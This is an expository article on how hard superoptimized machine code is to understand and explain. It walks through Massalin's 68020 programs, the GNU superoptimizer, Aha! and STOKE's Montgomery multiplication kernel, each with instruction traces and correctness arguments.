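# Legibility of superoptimized code and machine-discovered low-level algorithms

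## What superoptimized code is, and what it takes to explain it

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. Massalin coined the word in *Superoptimizer* (1987) for a program that tried machine code sequences for a Motorola processor, shortest first. Later systems guess at random, use a logic solver, or train a neural network by trial and error to pick the instructions.

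Superoptimized code is short, often a dozen instructions or fewer, and hard to follow. Massalin described the logic of a typical result as "really convoluted". Anyone who wants to use such code has to either work out why it works or accept not knowing. Papers, software patches and programmers' own accounts provide most of the evidence on how much work explaining it has taken so far, and on whether that work becomes unmanageable as the code gets longer.

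### Instructions, registers and flags

A processor runs a program as a list of instructions, each of which does one small thing: copy a number, add two numbers, compare them. It keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, a small set of named storage slots. On x86, the instruction set of most Intel and AMD processors, these have names such as rax, rbx and rdi. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, give four x86 instructions that put the numbers in rax and rbx in ascending order:

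```
mov   rdi, rax
cmp   rbx, rax
cmovl rax, rbx
cmovl rbx, rdi
```

The destination comes first in this notation, so the first line copies rax into rdi. The second compares rbx with rax and records the outcome in the flags, single bits that later instructions can read. The last two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if an earlier comparison came out a certain way. The "l" stands for "less", so rax and rbx trade values if rbx held the smaller number, and otherwise keep them.

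The carry flag matters more than the other flags in superoptimized code. The processor compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and discarding the result. If the number subtracted is larger, with both treated as unsigned (never negative), the subtraction has to borrow and the processor sets the carry flag. The cmovl above treats its numbers as signed and reads other flags, while its unsigned counterpart, cmovb (for "below"), reads the carry flag. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders, 2020) uses the unsigned form for the same swap.

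Most programmers would write the swap with a jump, an instruction that sends the processor to another place in the program. The code compares the numbers and jumps past the exchange if they are already in order. Jumps can be slow because a modern processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones. At a conditional jump it has to guess which way the program will go, and if it guesses wrong, it throws away the work it has begun. With random data, as Bingmann and colleagues point out, the comparison in a swap is close to a coin toss, so no method of guessing does well. A conditional move avoids the guess. Many superoptimized programs contain no jumps, and nearly all are loop-free, meaning they never jump backwards, so each instruction runs at most once.

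### Search in place of known rewrites

An ordinary compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, also improves code, using rewrites that its developers put there. For instance, it may replace multiplication by two with a shift of the bits one place to the left, and a reader can look up the developer's reason for adding that rule. *Minotaur* (2023), a paper on a superoptimizer for instructions that process several numbers at once, says that a traditional compiler attempts a fixed, perhaps very large, sequence of transformations, while a superoptimizer "meaningfully relies on search".

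*Blockchain Superoptimizer* (2020) defines the task as finding, for a given program p, a program p′ that is equivalent to p and minimizes a chosen cost function C, such as length or running time. Neither condition favors code that is easy to follow.

The first condition needs a specification, the statement of what the program should compute. Massalin's specifications were longer, plainer programs that did the same job. Ullrich and Hack instead required the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. (Without the second requirement, a program that copied one number into every register would pass.) The superoptimizer then needs an equivalence check, a test or proof that two programs give the same output for every allowed input. A proof takes more computation than a few test runs, which let some wrong programs through. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*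 (2018) uses the word "sound" only for superoptimizers that, apart from bugs in their own code, derive only correct optimizations.

For the two-value swap, the search is tiny. Ullrich and Hack allow plain moves, comparisons, and conditional moves for "less" and "greater". With three registers, that makes 21 distinct instructions and 21⁴, or 194,481, four-instruction programs. A computer can run them all on both orderings of two numbers and keep the ones that sort. The search works without the idea of saving a value before overwriting it. Ullrich and Hack report that sorting three values with four registers takes at least eleven instructions. There are about 7 × 10¹⁷ programs of that length, so finding programs this long requires a cleverer search.

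*CcNav* (2020), which describes a visualization tool for people who tune programs for speed, found that these experts work out what the compiler did by matching the machine code to the source, piece by piece. This method is unreliable for superoptimized code, because an addition in the source need not have any counterpart in the result. Massalin's program, for example, replaced one sequence with "another completely different sequence".

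### Trace, proof and rationale

An explanation of a piece of code can stop at different depths, and a good deal of confusion about whether people "understand" superoptimized code comes from running them together. The shallowest is a trace, an account of what each instruction does to the stored values. For the swap, starting from 9 and 4, it looks like this:

| Instruction | What happens | rax | rbx | rdi |
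|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 9 | 4 | – |
| mov rdi, rax | copy rax into rdi | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| cmp rbx, rax | 4 is less than 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| cmovl rax, rbx | copy, because "less" | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| cmovl rbx, rdi | copy, because "less" | 4 | 9 | 9 |

This covers only one pair of numbers. A correctness proof is an argument or computation showing that the output is right for every allowed input. Ullrich and Hack's programs contain no constants, so they can only compare the inputs with each other, and their behavior depends only on the order of the inputs. Two numbers can arrive in two orders, three in six, and four in 24. Ullrich and Hack run the program on each order, which is enough to prove that it sorts every input.

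Testing a sorting program on every ordering of distinct numbers can miss errors that occur only on ties. Ullrich and Hack treat ties as harmless because equal numbers may come out in either order. But a program could write its answer with one move that runs on "less" and another that runs on "greater". It would sort distinct numbers correctly, but when two numbers were equal, neither move would run and the program would return whatever values were already in the registers. Ties therefore need a separate check. The four-instruction swap passes it, since a tie leaves both registers unchanged.

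The third level is the rationale, an explanation of why the code works that would let a reader change it or work it out again. For the swap, the rationale is roughly that an x86 move overwrites its destination, so an exchange needs a third place to keep one of the values. Moves don't change the flags, so one comparison can serve both conditional moves, which exchange the values without a jump. A reader who knows this can rewrite the code without the listing, sort in descending order by changing each cmovl to cmovg, or handle unsigned numbers with cmovb. To carry a second value along with each number, Bingmann and colleagues used four conditional moves and two saved values.

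A program can have one of these without the others. Running the swap on both orderings gives a proof but no rationale. A programmer can understand the rationale but use `cmovb` by mistake and get negative numbers wrong. There is no sharp test for when a rationale is good enough, but a decent practical one is whether someone who knows it could change the code.

Massalin's paper contains a program for nearly the same job, and it shows the distance between the levels better than the swap does. It uses no conditional moves. The unsigned numbers X and Y start in registers d0 and d1, and the program leaves the larger in d0 and the smaller in d1. Here the destination comes last:

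| Instruction | If Y > X | If Y ≤ X |
|---|---|---|
| sub.l d1,d0 | carry = 1, d0 = X − Y | carry = 0, d0 = X − Y |
| subx.l d2,d2 | d2 = all ones | d2 = 0 |
| and.l d0,d2 | d2 = X − Y | d2 = 0 |
| eor.l d2,d0 | d0 = 0 | d0 = X − Y |
| add.l d1,d0 | d0 = Y | d0 = X |
| add.l d2,d1 | d1 = X | d1 = Y |

The second instruction subtracts d2 from itself and then subtracts the carry as well, which leaves either 0 or −1, and −1 in binary is all ones. The fourth, an "exclusive or", flips the bits of d0 wherever d2 has a one. Between them the two columns cover every pair of inputs, so the table is a trace and, very nearly as it stands, a proof. (When Y is the larger, X − Y wraps around below zero, and adding Y wraps it back.)

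Massalin printed a table of this kind beside the code but did not explain in prose how the six instructions fit together. The paper's conclusion does identify one idiom, a short instruction sequence with a known purpose that recurs in many programs. The sequence is subtract, "and", add, and it selects one of two values depending on a third.

Explaining why the whole program works takes a few more sentences. The first two instructions turn the comparison into a mask, a register that is all ones or all zeros. The next two use the mask to leave X − Y in one register and zero in the other. Adding Y to both registers then gives X in one and Y in the other, and the mask determines which register holds which.

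Knowing this, a reader can see a precondition, a fact about the inputs that must hold for the code to give the right answer. The numbers must be unsigned, because the mask comes from the carry flag. If the program is given −1 and 1 as signed numbers, it returns −1 as the larger, because −1 has the same bits as the largest unsigned number. The fix is to flip the top bit of both numbers beforehand and flip it back afterwards. A reader who had only checked the table row by row would have little reason to think of it.

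### What is known about readers

There appears to be no controlled study of people reading superoptimized code, though this is based only on searches of the preprint literature, which may have missed one. There are experiments on similar kinds of code.

Wyrich and colleagues (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand source code. The median study had 34 participants, and in just over half of the studies every participant was a student. Java was by far the most common language, used in 45 of the 95 studies. These results carry over poorly to six lines of machine code with no names.

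Deliberately obscured code is a closer comparison. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates short Python and JavaScript functions and asked what each would output for a given input. They were right 40.46% of the time with the original code and 31.09% of the time when it had both meaningless names and scrambled control flow. The original code took them an average of 140 seconds, and obscured code of any kind took about a minute longer. Scrambled control flow did far more harm than meaningless names. Superoptimized code has no names, but its control flow is often a straight line, the simplest possible, so it often lacks the feature that did the most harm. The task also measured only whether people could trace the code, which is a common limitation. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*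 (2021) counted 40 studies that asked people for information about code and 15 that asked them to act on it, for instance by fixing a bug, which comes nearer to testing whether they understand its rationale.

One experiment is relevant to the third level. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) gave one group source code with labels naming the algorithms in it, compared them with a control group on comprehension and maintenance exercises, and found that the labels improved comprehension. Naming the method is the start of a rationale, but the method in a newly discovered program doesn't have a name yet.

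Reverse engineers read low-level code to work out what a program does without its source. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) found 14 of them renaming variables as they went. Renaming would help less than usual in Massalin's program, because d2 is a mask after the second instruction and may be a difference after the third. Experiments with reverse engineers are hard to run. *dewolf* (2022), a paper on a decompiler (a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code), explains that few professionals exist, that fewer will take part, and that most would not give much more than 30 minutes. Two recent user studies of decompiled code, in *FidelityGPT* (2025) and *ALT4Decompile* (2025), had 15 and 12 participants.

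Researchers therefore often use simple counts to measure readability. According to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a review of the field, the usual measures include lines of code, number of variables, number of branches and use of "goto". Massalin's six instructions would count as very readable by those measures, so they are not much use here. Other researchers have language models judge readability. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) averaged the scores of three models and found that decompiled code became less readable as compilers optimized harder for speed, but that code optimized for size scored better than code from the two most aggressive speed settings. This hints that shortness alone may not be what makes code hard to read. The evidence is weak, because a compiler's size setting still applies known rewrites and no person judged the code.

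Without experiments, the effort needed to explain code has to be estimated from the published record. One measure is the length of the explanation, though this also depends on whether it was written for beginners or colleagues. Another is how long the explanation took to appear. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) explained the short sorting routines found by Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system within days of their announcement. But code from a famous laboratory attracts more readers than an obscure listing, so it may be explained sooner even if it is no easier to understand. This measure also misses failed attempts, which leave no publication date.

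Whether people rewrote the code before using it may be the best sign of whether they understood it. *Souper* (2017), which describes a superoptimizer for compiler code, reports that developers of two major compilers, LLVM and Microsoft's, implemented optimizations the tool had suggested. To write such an optimization into a compiler by hand, a developer usually has to work out when it applies, which requires knowing at least part of why it works.

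## Exhaustive search: Massalin's superoptimizer and its successors

Massalin's superoptimizer needed a plain program as its specification and a table of allowed instructions, usually a small subset of the Motorola 68020's instruction set. It generated every one-instruction program the table allowed, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until one matched the specification.

The slow part was deciding whether two programs did the same job. The first version expressed each program's output as a logical formula in the bits of the input and compared the formulas term by term. This amounts to a proof of equivalence, but the formula for an addition or a multiplication can have about 2³¹ terms. This version checked about 40 programs a second, enough to find programs of up to three instructions. Massalin then ran each candidate on a few test inputs instead, which raised the rate to 50,000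 a second.

Massalin picked the test inputs by hand so that wrong programs would fail early. For the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, the first three were −1000, 0 and 456. A program that always gives the same answer, or that returns its input unchanged, fails on at least one of these. Any program that passed then had to return the correct result for every integer from −1024 to 1024.

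The superoptimizer also skipped sequences that could not be part of a shortest program, such as an "and" whose result the next instruction overwrites, or any sequence with the same effect as a shorter one. Massalin kept these sequences in lookup tables, which a person could fill in or the slow logical check could generate.

Finally, a person read the surviving programs. Massalin called this "not difficult" for programs of about 4 to 13 instructions and had not yet found a wrong one. Reading the output was therefore part of the equivalence check, which some later superoptimizers do with a logic solver.

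The longest direct searches produced 12-instruction programs after several hours on a 16 MHz machine. At 50,000 programs a second, a search could test 900 million programs in five hours. Even with only six choices for each instruction, there are more than two billion possible 12-instruction programs, so these searches must have depended heavily on pruning and a short instruction table.

"Shortest" also means shortest only among programs built from the instructions in the table. Granlund and Kenner, in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), noticed that one of Massalin's programs, which multiplies by 625 in seven instructions, can be shortened. The 68020 has an address calculation instruction, lea, that can multiply by 5. Since 625 is 5⁴, six instructions are enough: four leas and two copies between registers.

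### Four instructions for the sign of a number

Signum is Massalin's main example. Sun's C compiler used nine instructions for it. By Massalin's estimate most programmers would need eight, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found four:

```
add.l  d0,d0
subx.l d1,d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1,d1
```

The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends in d1. The "x" in the last three instructions stands for "extend", a second copy of the carry flag. According to Motorola's *M68000 Family Programmer's Reference Manual*, an addition sets both to the same value, while an "and" clears the carry flag and leaves the extend flag unchanged. Massalin calls both "carry", and the distinction doesn't matter for signum.

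Each of the last three instructions uses the carry and then sets it again. The second subtracts d1 and the carry from d1, the third computes 0 − d0 − carry, and the fourth adds d1 and the carry to d1. Four inputs cover the interesting cases:

| Instruction | x = 7 | x = 0 | x = −5 | x = −2³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 1 |
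| subx.l d1,d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| negx.l d0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = −1, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 | d1 = −1 |

The last column shows the edge case, where x is −2³¹, the most negative 32-bit integer. In binary, this is a one followed by 31 zeros. Doubling it pushes the one into the carry and leaves zero in d0. Doubling zero also leaves zero in d0, so only the carry distinguishes the two cases.

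If the third instruction of the signum program were a plain neg, which ignores the incoming carry, the program would return −2 for the input −2³¹, because neg would compute 0 − 0 with no borrow. The program would still be right for every other 32-bit input. The test inputs Massalin lists for signum would not have exposed the mistake, because none is below −1024.

Massalin explains the program in one paragraph of about 120 words, which goes through the instructions in order and then through the negative, zero and positive cases. This trace is close to a proof, but it is imprecise about one subtle step. It says that negx sets the carry "if and only if d0 was nonzero", which is true of the original x but not always of the value in d0 when negx runs. If x was −2³¹, d0 is zero by then and negx still sets the carry.

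The first two instructions compute a number s, which is −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The third sets the carry c to 1 unless x was zero. The fourth computes 2s + c, which gives −1, 0 or 1.

The same formula explains the three-instruction version that Massalin gives for Intel's 8086. There, cwd fills dx with the sign of ax, which produces s in one step, neg ax sets the carry unless x is zero, and adc dx,dx computes 2s + c. A programmer's blog post, *Code Gems* (2009), prints a 32-bit version with a note that the second instruction sets the carry if x is positive. If that were true, every negative number would give −2. The code itself is correct, so running it would not reveal the error in the note.

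### Idioms learned from several outputs

For Massalin, one of the most interesting results was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together. It came from noticing the same short sequences in different outputs. One of them, the first half of signum, doubles a register, then subtracts it from itself with the carry, which produces a mask of all ones for a negative number and all zeros otherwise.

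The absolute-value program builds this mask from a copy of x. It then flips the bits of x wherever the mask has a one, and subtracts the mask. When x is negative, this flips every bit and adds 1, which is how these processors negate a number. Otherwise, neither step changes x. The five instructions are nearly self-explanatory to someone who already knows the mask.

The minimum program is little more than the other idiom, selection by mask. The maximum program is a variation on it:

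| Minimum of X and Y | Maximum of X and Y |
|---|---|
| sub.l d1,d0 | sub.l d1,d0 |
| subx.l d2,d2 | subx.l d2,d2 |
| and.l d2,d0 | or.l d2,d0 |
| add.l d1,d0 | addx.l d1,d0 |

Both begin like the six-instruction program that returns the larger and the smaller number together, by putting X − Y in d0 and the mask in d2. For the minimum, the "and" and the addition then select X or Y.

The maximum program is trickier. If Y is larger, the "or" fills d0 with ones, which makes it −1. The last instruction then adds Y and the carry, which is still 1, giving −1 + Y + 1 = Y. If Y isn't larger, d0 still holds X − Y, the carry is 0, and the sum is X. Here the extend flag does matter, because the carry must still be available after the "or". Someone who knew only the idiom might change "and" to "or", keep the plain addition, and get Y − 1 whenever Y was larger.

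Turning the carry into a mask is now a standard trick. Lockless Inc explains the x86 version, which subtracts a register from itself with sbb, in about two sentences. In the LLVM compiler discussion *Fold signum(x) into scmp(x, 0)*, AZero13 (2025) suggested an x86 signum that doubles x and uses sbb to make the mask, but wasn't sure the compiler could be made to produce it. Programmers may well have found the trick independently of Massalin.

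Some of the outputs need no idioms. To multiply by 29, Massalin's program computes 16x, subtracts x to get 15x, doubles that to 30x and subtracts x again. For division by a constant, the search found nothing cleverer than multiplying by the reciprocal. The confusing listings tend to keep part of the answer in the carry flag, or to treat the same register as a number in one line and as a row of bits in the next.

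### The decimal converter

The longest program in the paper converts decimal digits to ordinary binary. In the decimal format each digit takes four bits, so 47 is stored as hexadecimal 47 (written 0x47), which a processor reads as 4 × 16 + 7, or 71. Massalin began with two digits:

```
move.b d0,d1
and.b  #$F0,d1
lsr.b  #3,d1
sub.b  d1,d0
sub.b  d1,d0
sub.b  d1,d0
```

For 0x47, which is 71 in decimal, the "and" keeps the upper digit, which is worth 64, and the shift divides that by 8. Subtracting the resulting 8 three times gives 71 − 24 = 47. Massalin supplied the algebra for any digits H and L. The register holds 16H + L and should hold 10H + L, so the program has to subtract 6H. The shift produces 2H, which the program subtracts three times.

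The eight-digit version has 18 instructions, beyond the reach of a single search. The superoptimizer found it in three pieces, separated here by blank lines:

```
move.l d0,d1
and.l  #$F0F0F0F0,d1
lsr.l  #3,d1
sub.l  d1,d0
sub.l  d1,d0
sub.l  d1,d0

move.l d0,d1
and.l  #$FF00FF00,d1
lsr.l  #1,d1
sub.l  d1,d0
lsr.l  #2,d1
sub.l  d1,d0
lsr.l  #3,d1
add.l  d1,d0

move.l d0,d1
swap   d1
mulu   #$D8F0,d1
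sub.l  d1,d0
```

The first piece is the two-digit program with a wider mask, and it converts four pairs of digits at once. Massalin found this the "most amazing" part. The pairs don't affect each other because no subtraction takes a pair below zero, which would require a borrow from its neighbor. Given 12345678, this piece leaves 12, 34, 56 and 78 in the four bytes of d0.

The second piece combines the bytes in pairs. In each half of the register, the upper byte, a, contributes 256a but should contribute 100a. The shifts produce 128a, 32a and 4a. Subtracting the first two from 256a and adding the third gives 100a, so the halves now hold 1234 and 5678. In the last piece, the upper half contributes 65,536 times its value but should contribute 10,000 times its value. The difference, 55,536, is 0xD8F0 in hexadecimal.

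Each of the three pieces subtracts the excess weight from the upper part of a number. A programmer who knows this could add a fourth piece and handle 16 digits on a 64-bit machine. Line for line, the converter is easier to explain than signum, partly because a person had decided to build it in stages.

The code was sometimes copied without its explanations. A few months after the paper appeared, Torek (1988), in *ASPLOS*, copied most of the 68020 programs into a post on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The post has one-line comments on each program's inputs and outputs, but it leaves out the algebra for the converter and doesn't explain how signum works.

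Massalin recommended using the superoptimizer for small sections of a hand-written program while keeping "the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Massalin had used it this way to fit printf, the C library's text-formatting function, into 500 bytes. With this approach, a reader who knew the purpose of each puzzling sequence could follow the rest of the program without understanding how the sequence worked, though the sequence itself would be no easier to understand.

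### The GNU superoptimizer and GCC

Granlund and Kenner built the GNU superoptimizer (GSO) and used it to improve the code that the GNU C compiler (GCC) produced for IBM's RS/6000 processor. They wanted a fast way to put 1 in a register if a comparison was true and 0 if it was false. The obvious method, comparing and then copying out the result, took six or seven clock cycles. That was slower than a jump, and IBM researchers advised against it.

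GSO also tried short sequences first and filtered them with test inputs. But it simulated the instructions in C, so it could run on one kind of computer and search for code to run on another. It never generated an instruction that read a register or carry flag before it was set, and it tried only five constants. All the searches in the paper took a few seconds, although a five-instruction search with three inputs could take most of an hour.

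GSO found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16 comparisons that Granlund and Kenner wanted. Some of the RS/6000's own architects had led them to believe that for many of these no such sequence existed. The test for zero needs two instructions, with the destination first:

```
sfi r4,r3,0
ae  r5,r4,r3
```

The first computes −r3 and sets the carry only if r3 is zero. The second adds −r3, r3 and the carry, so the first two cancel and the carry is left. Granlund and Kenner explain this in a paragraph, but most of their sequences appear only in tables. One of the unexplained entries is a signum a full instruction shorter than Massalin's for the 68020:

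```
a   r4,r3,r3
sfe r5,r3,r4
sfe r6,r5,r3
```

On this machine sfe subtracts its second register from its third, subtracts 1 and adds the carry. The first instruction doubles x and leaves a carry, c, that is 1 if x is negative. The second computes 2x − x − 1 + c, or x − 1 + c, and leaves a new carry, d, that is 1 only if x is positive. The third computes x − (x − 1 + c) − 1 + d. As in the test for zero, everything except the two carries cancels, leaving d − c, which is 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative. A C programmer might have written the same formula, but it is hard to recognize in the listing.

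Knowing one processor can mislead someone reading code for another. After a subtraction, the RS/6000 sets its carry to 1 if there was no borrow, the opposite of the Motorola and Intel convention. Granlund and Kenner mention that this surprised "at least one quite proficient assembler language programmer" who had written compilers for both the RS/6000 and Intel's i386.

Superoptimized code can also contain details that serve no purpose. An early version of GSO could not set a register to a constant, so in several sequences it used an "and" that cleared every bit except the sign bit, when setting the register to zero would have been simpler. The sign bit did not affect the later instructions, so a reader trying to work out why the code preserved it would find no reason.

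When GSO found several sequences, Granlund and Kenner preferred ones that accepted constants as inputs, used few extra registers, and could put the result in the same register as an input, but they did not consider ease of reading. They then wrote a pattern for GCC by hand, giving the expression to match and the instructions to print. For example, to compute a + (b <= c) for unsigned b and c, GCC prints one instruction that subtracts b from c and another that adds the carry to a. This is shorter than computing b <= c alone, because the RS/6000 has no single instruction for copying the carry into a register. They advised checking each sequence by hand, since GSO only tests its results.

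A pattern of this kind states what the instructions compute, but a later maintainer may also need to know why anyone wanted it. In 2000, David Edelsohn of IBM went through GCC's RS/6000 patterns, trying "to understand why certain patterns were written the way they were" (Edelsohn (2000), in *[RFC] PowerPC SCC cleanup*). One of the patterns he proposed to delete returns y if x is at least zero, and zero otherwise. Its two instructions match an entry in Granlund and Kenner's tables, although his message doesn't say where the pattern came from. A comment above the pattern gave the expression it computed. Edelsohn called it "cute", but he could not get GCC to use it and didn't know when it would be particularly useful.

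Another GCC developer, Boessenkool (2014), in *[PATCH 07/10] rs6000*, replaced dozens of the fixed comparison patterns with more general descriptions of the individual carry instructions, which the compiler could combine itself. For unsigned comparisons, the new code subtracts, turns the carry into a mask and adjusts the result, the idiom that Massalin's outputs had made familiar. According to a comment in the patch, the combined forms then "magically work out just right". The patch removed 1,195 lines and added 400.

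### Aha! and the cost of one more instruction

Henry Warren's Aha!, a later superoptimizer based on Massalin's idea, prints an algebraic formula beside each program it finds. *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), its manual, gives this one for the absolute value of x:

`(((x >>s 30) | 1)*x)`

Shifting x right by 30 places, with copies of the sign bit filling the gap, leaves 0 or 1 if x isn't negative and −2 or −1 if it is. The "or" turns the first pair into 1 and the second into −1, so the formula multiplies x by its own sign. This is much easier to see in the formula than in three lines of machine code. The formula doesn't show why the shift is 30 places, but that number isn't special, since Aha! also prints the same program with 31.

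A harder problem is to swap the two lowest bits of x. The straightforward code takes seven instructions. Aha! found 20 four-instruction solutions, 12 of which use division, including this one:

`(((x << 30)/((x << 30) - 1)) + x)`

Even as a formula it is baffling until one works through the four cases. Shifting x left by 30 places discards all but its two lowest bits. If y is the result, the rest of the formula adds y/(y − 1), rounded toward zero, to x:

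| Lowest bits of x | y | y − 1 | Quotient | Lowest bits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ − 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | −2³¹ | 2³¹ − 1 (wraps around) | −1 | 01 |
| 11 | −2³⁰ | −2³⁰ − 1 | 0 | 11 |

The division determines whether the program adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves x unchanged. The table proves the program correct, since only the lowest two bits affect the quotient. Aha! had only tested it on a list of sample values, and *A Hacker's Assistant* tells users to check for themselves that a solution works for every input.

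On a 667 MHz Pentium III, the three-instruction search for the absolute value took 0.33 seconds and the four-instruction search for the bit swap took 101 seconds, about 306 times as long. These are different problems, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The manual gives an estimated factor of about 350 for the next step, which would bring a five-instruction search to about 10 hours. At the same rate, six instructions would take nearly five months.

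Aha! cannot handle the carry flag, so it could not have found Massalin's signum. Its manual, *A Hacker's Assistant*, considers adding carry support, partly because the earlier superoptimizers had found unexpected solutions that used the flag, but calls the idea "A little gross and pretty ugly." The formulas would need special plus signs for additions that set or use the carry, and a reader often couldn't tell which operation a given carry came from.

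## Random search: STOKE on x86-64

Trying every program in order of length becomes impractical after a few instructions, as the timings for Aha! show. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a program that instead changes a sequence of instructions at random and keeps or discards each change according to a score. STOKE may miss the best program and cannot confirm that it has found it, but it can handle longer programs and many more kinds of instruction. Massalin allowed 10 to 15 kinds in the longest searches, while STOKE uses a large part of the nearly 400 on x86-64, the 64-bit version of x86.

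### Random edits and a cost

STOKE works on a list of 50 slots, each of which holds an instruction or is empty. At each step it changes an instruction's operation, changes one of the registers or constants an instruction uses, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot.

It then gives the edited program a cost. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), a later paper that builds on STOKE, writes the cost like this, with ωₑ and ωₚ as adjustable weights:

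`cost = ωₑ × eq + ωₚ × perf`

The first term, eq, measures how wrong the program is. STOKE runs the program on 32 test inputs, counts the output bits that differ from the original program's, and adds penalties for faults such as illegal memory reads. The second term, perf, estimates how slow the program is by adding up the latency of each instruction, which is the number of clock cycles it usually takes to produce its result.

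STOKE then sends any program that passes every test to a validator, which uses a logic solver to look for an input on which the program and the original differ. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests. The validator is far too slow to run at every step. On Schkufza and colleagues' examples, it completed well under 100 checks a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs a second.

STOKE counts the wrong bits in a program's output, so programs that are nearly right get partial credit. It also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, minus a small fixed penalty. Without credit for misplaced values, one of the main searches in the paper did only slightly better than picking programs at random.

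A search that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck at a program that no single edit could improve. STOKE therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling that sometimes accepts a change for the worse. The probability of accepting an edit is

`min(1, exp(−β × (new cost − old cost)))`

where β is a constant that Schkufza and colleagues set to 0.1. (One of their equations has the ratio of the two costs in place of the difference, but the rest of their derivation needs the difference.) An edit that lowers the cost always goes through. If an edit adds 10 to the cost, the probability is e⁻¹, or about 37%. An edit that makes one more bit wrong in each of the 32 tests adds 32, and its probability is e⁻³·², or about 4%. Over a long enough run, the search spends more of its time on programs with lower costs.

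Neither term rewards readability, so two correct programs with the same total latency score the same even if one is much harder to understand. At the end, STOKE measures the actual running times of the best candidates and returns the fastest.

### Starting from random instructions

An early version of STOKE started with unoptimized code from the LLVM compiler and improved it one edit at a time. It regularly produced code as good as GCC's at -O3, a setting that applies most of GCC's optimizations, but it rarely matched code written by experts.

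Schkufza and colleagues explain this by noting that small edits can remove a wasted instruction or replace a slow one, but the result still follows the original program's plan. To reach a program with a different plan, the search would have to build it beside the old one, with the score getting worse at each step, and delete the old one only at the end. The acceptance rule permits this, but it would almost never happen in practice.

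STOKE splits the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and tries only to match the original program's outputs, ignoring speed. The optimization phase starts from programs already known to be correct, including the original, and scores candidates on both correctness and speed. Each phase had 30 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

A program from the synthesis phase may have nothing in common with the original except what it computes, so a reader may find nothing in the source that corresponds to it.

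Synthesis works only when a partly correct program produces a partly correct output. One test program, for example, rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single one in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. The search favors that program because its error is so small, although nothing in it is a step toward the right answer. Synthesis failed on this and two other test programs, so STOKE had to improve the original code instead.

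### Montgomery multiplication in eleven instructions

The paper's main example is a Montgomery multiplication kernel from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Montgomery multiplication is a fast way to do many multiplications modulo the same number, which RSA encryption needs, according to the lecture slides *Superoptimization*. The kernel, a short routine that larger programs call very often, multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds two more to the product.

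LLVM's unoptimized version has 116 lines. GCC's optimized version has 27 instructions, and STOKE's has 11. STOKE's code ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than the assembly code that experts had written by hand for OpenSSL. In this notation the destination comes last:

```
shlq 32, rcx
mov  edx, edx
xorq rdx, rcx
movq rcx, rax
mulq rsi
addq r8, rdi
adcq 0, rdx
addq rdi, rax
adcq 0, rdx
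movq rdx, r8
movq rax, rdi
```

One of the numbers to multiply is in rsi. The other is split into two 32-bit halves, in ecx and edx, the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit registers rcx and rdx. The numbers to add are in rdi and r8.

GCC's version follows the source code. It also splits the first number in half, multiplies each half of one number by each half of the other, and adds up the four products, shifting and carrying as needed. STOKE's version joins the two halves of the second number, then multiplies the two 64-bit numbers with a single instruction, mulq, which returns all 128 bits of the product.

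Schkufza and colleagues explain this difference in one paragraph, and a comment above the code gives the formula it computes. The only instruction they explain individually is the "strange looking" `mov edx, edx`. It copies the lower half of a register to itself, which also sets the upper half to zero, as every 32-bit register write does on x86-64.

The first instruction shifts one half of the number into the upper 32 bits of rcx, and the second clears everything above the other half. The two halves no longer overlap, so the "exclusive or" joins them. The multiplication always takes one of its inputs from rax and leaves its result in rdx (the upper half) and rax (the lower half). The program then adds the two extra numbers, adds their sum to the lower half, and adds the carry from each addition to the upper half.

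Anyone who changes the code has to keep the first addition after the multiplication, because mulq overwrites the carry flag. The program has no code for results that need more than 128 bits, and it doesn't need any, because the largest possible result is (2⁶⁴ − 1)² + 2 × (2⁶⁴ − 1), which equals 2¹²⁸ − 1.

Schkufza and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the fastest possible program for the job on x86-64. It is not the shortest. Once the roles of the registers are clear, two of the copies turn out to be unnecessary:

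```
shlq 32, rcx
mov  edx, eax
xorq rcx, rax
mulq rsi
addq r8, rdi
adcq 0, rdx
addq rax, rdi
adcq 0, rdx
movq rdx, r8
```

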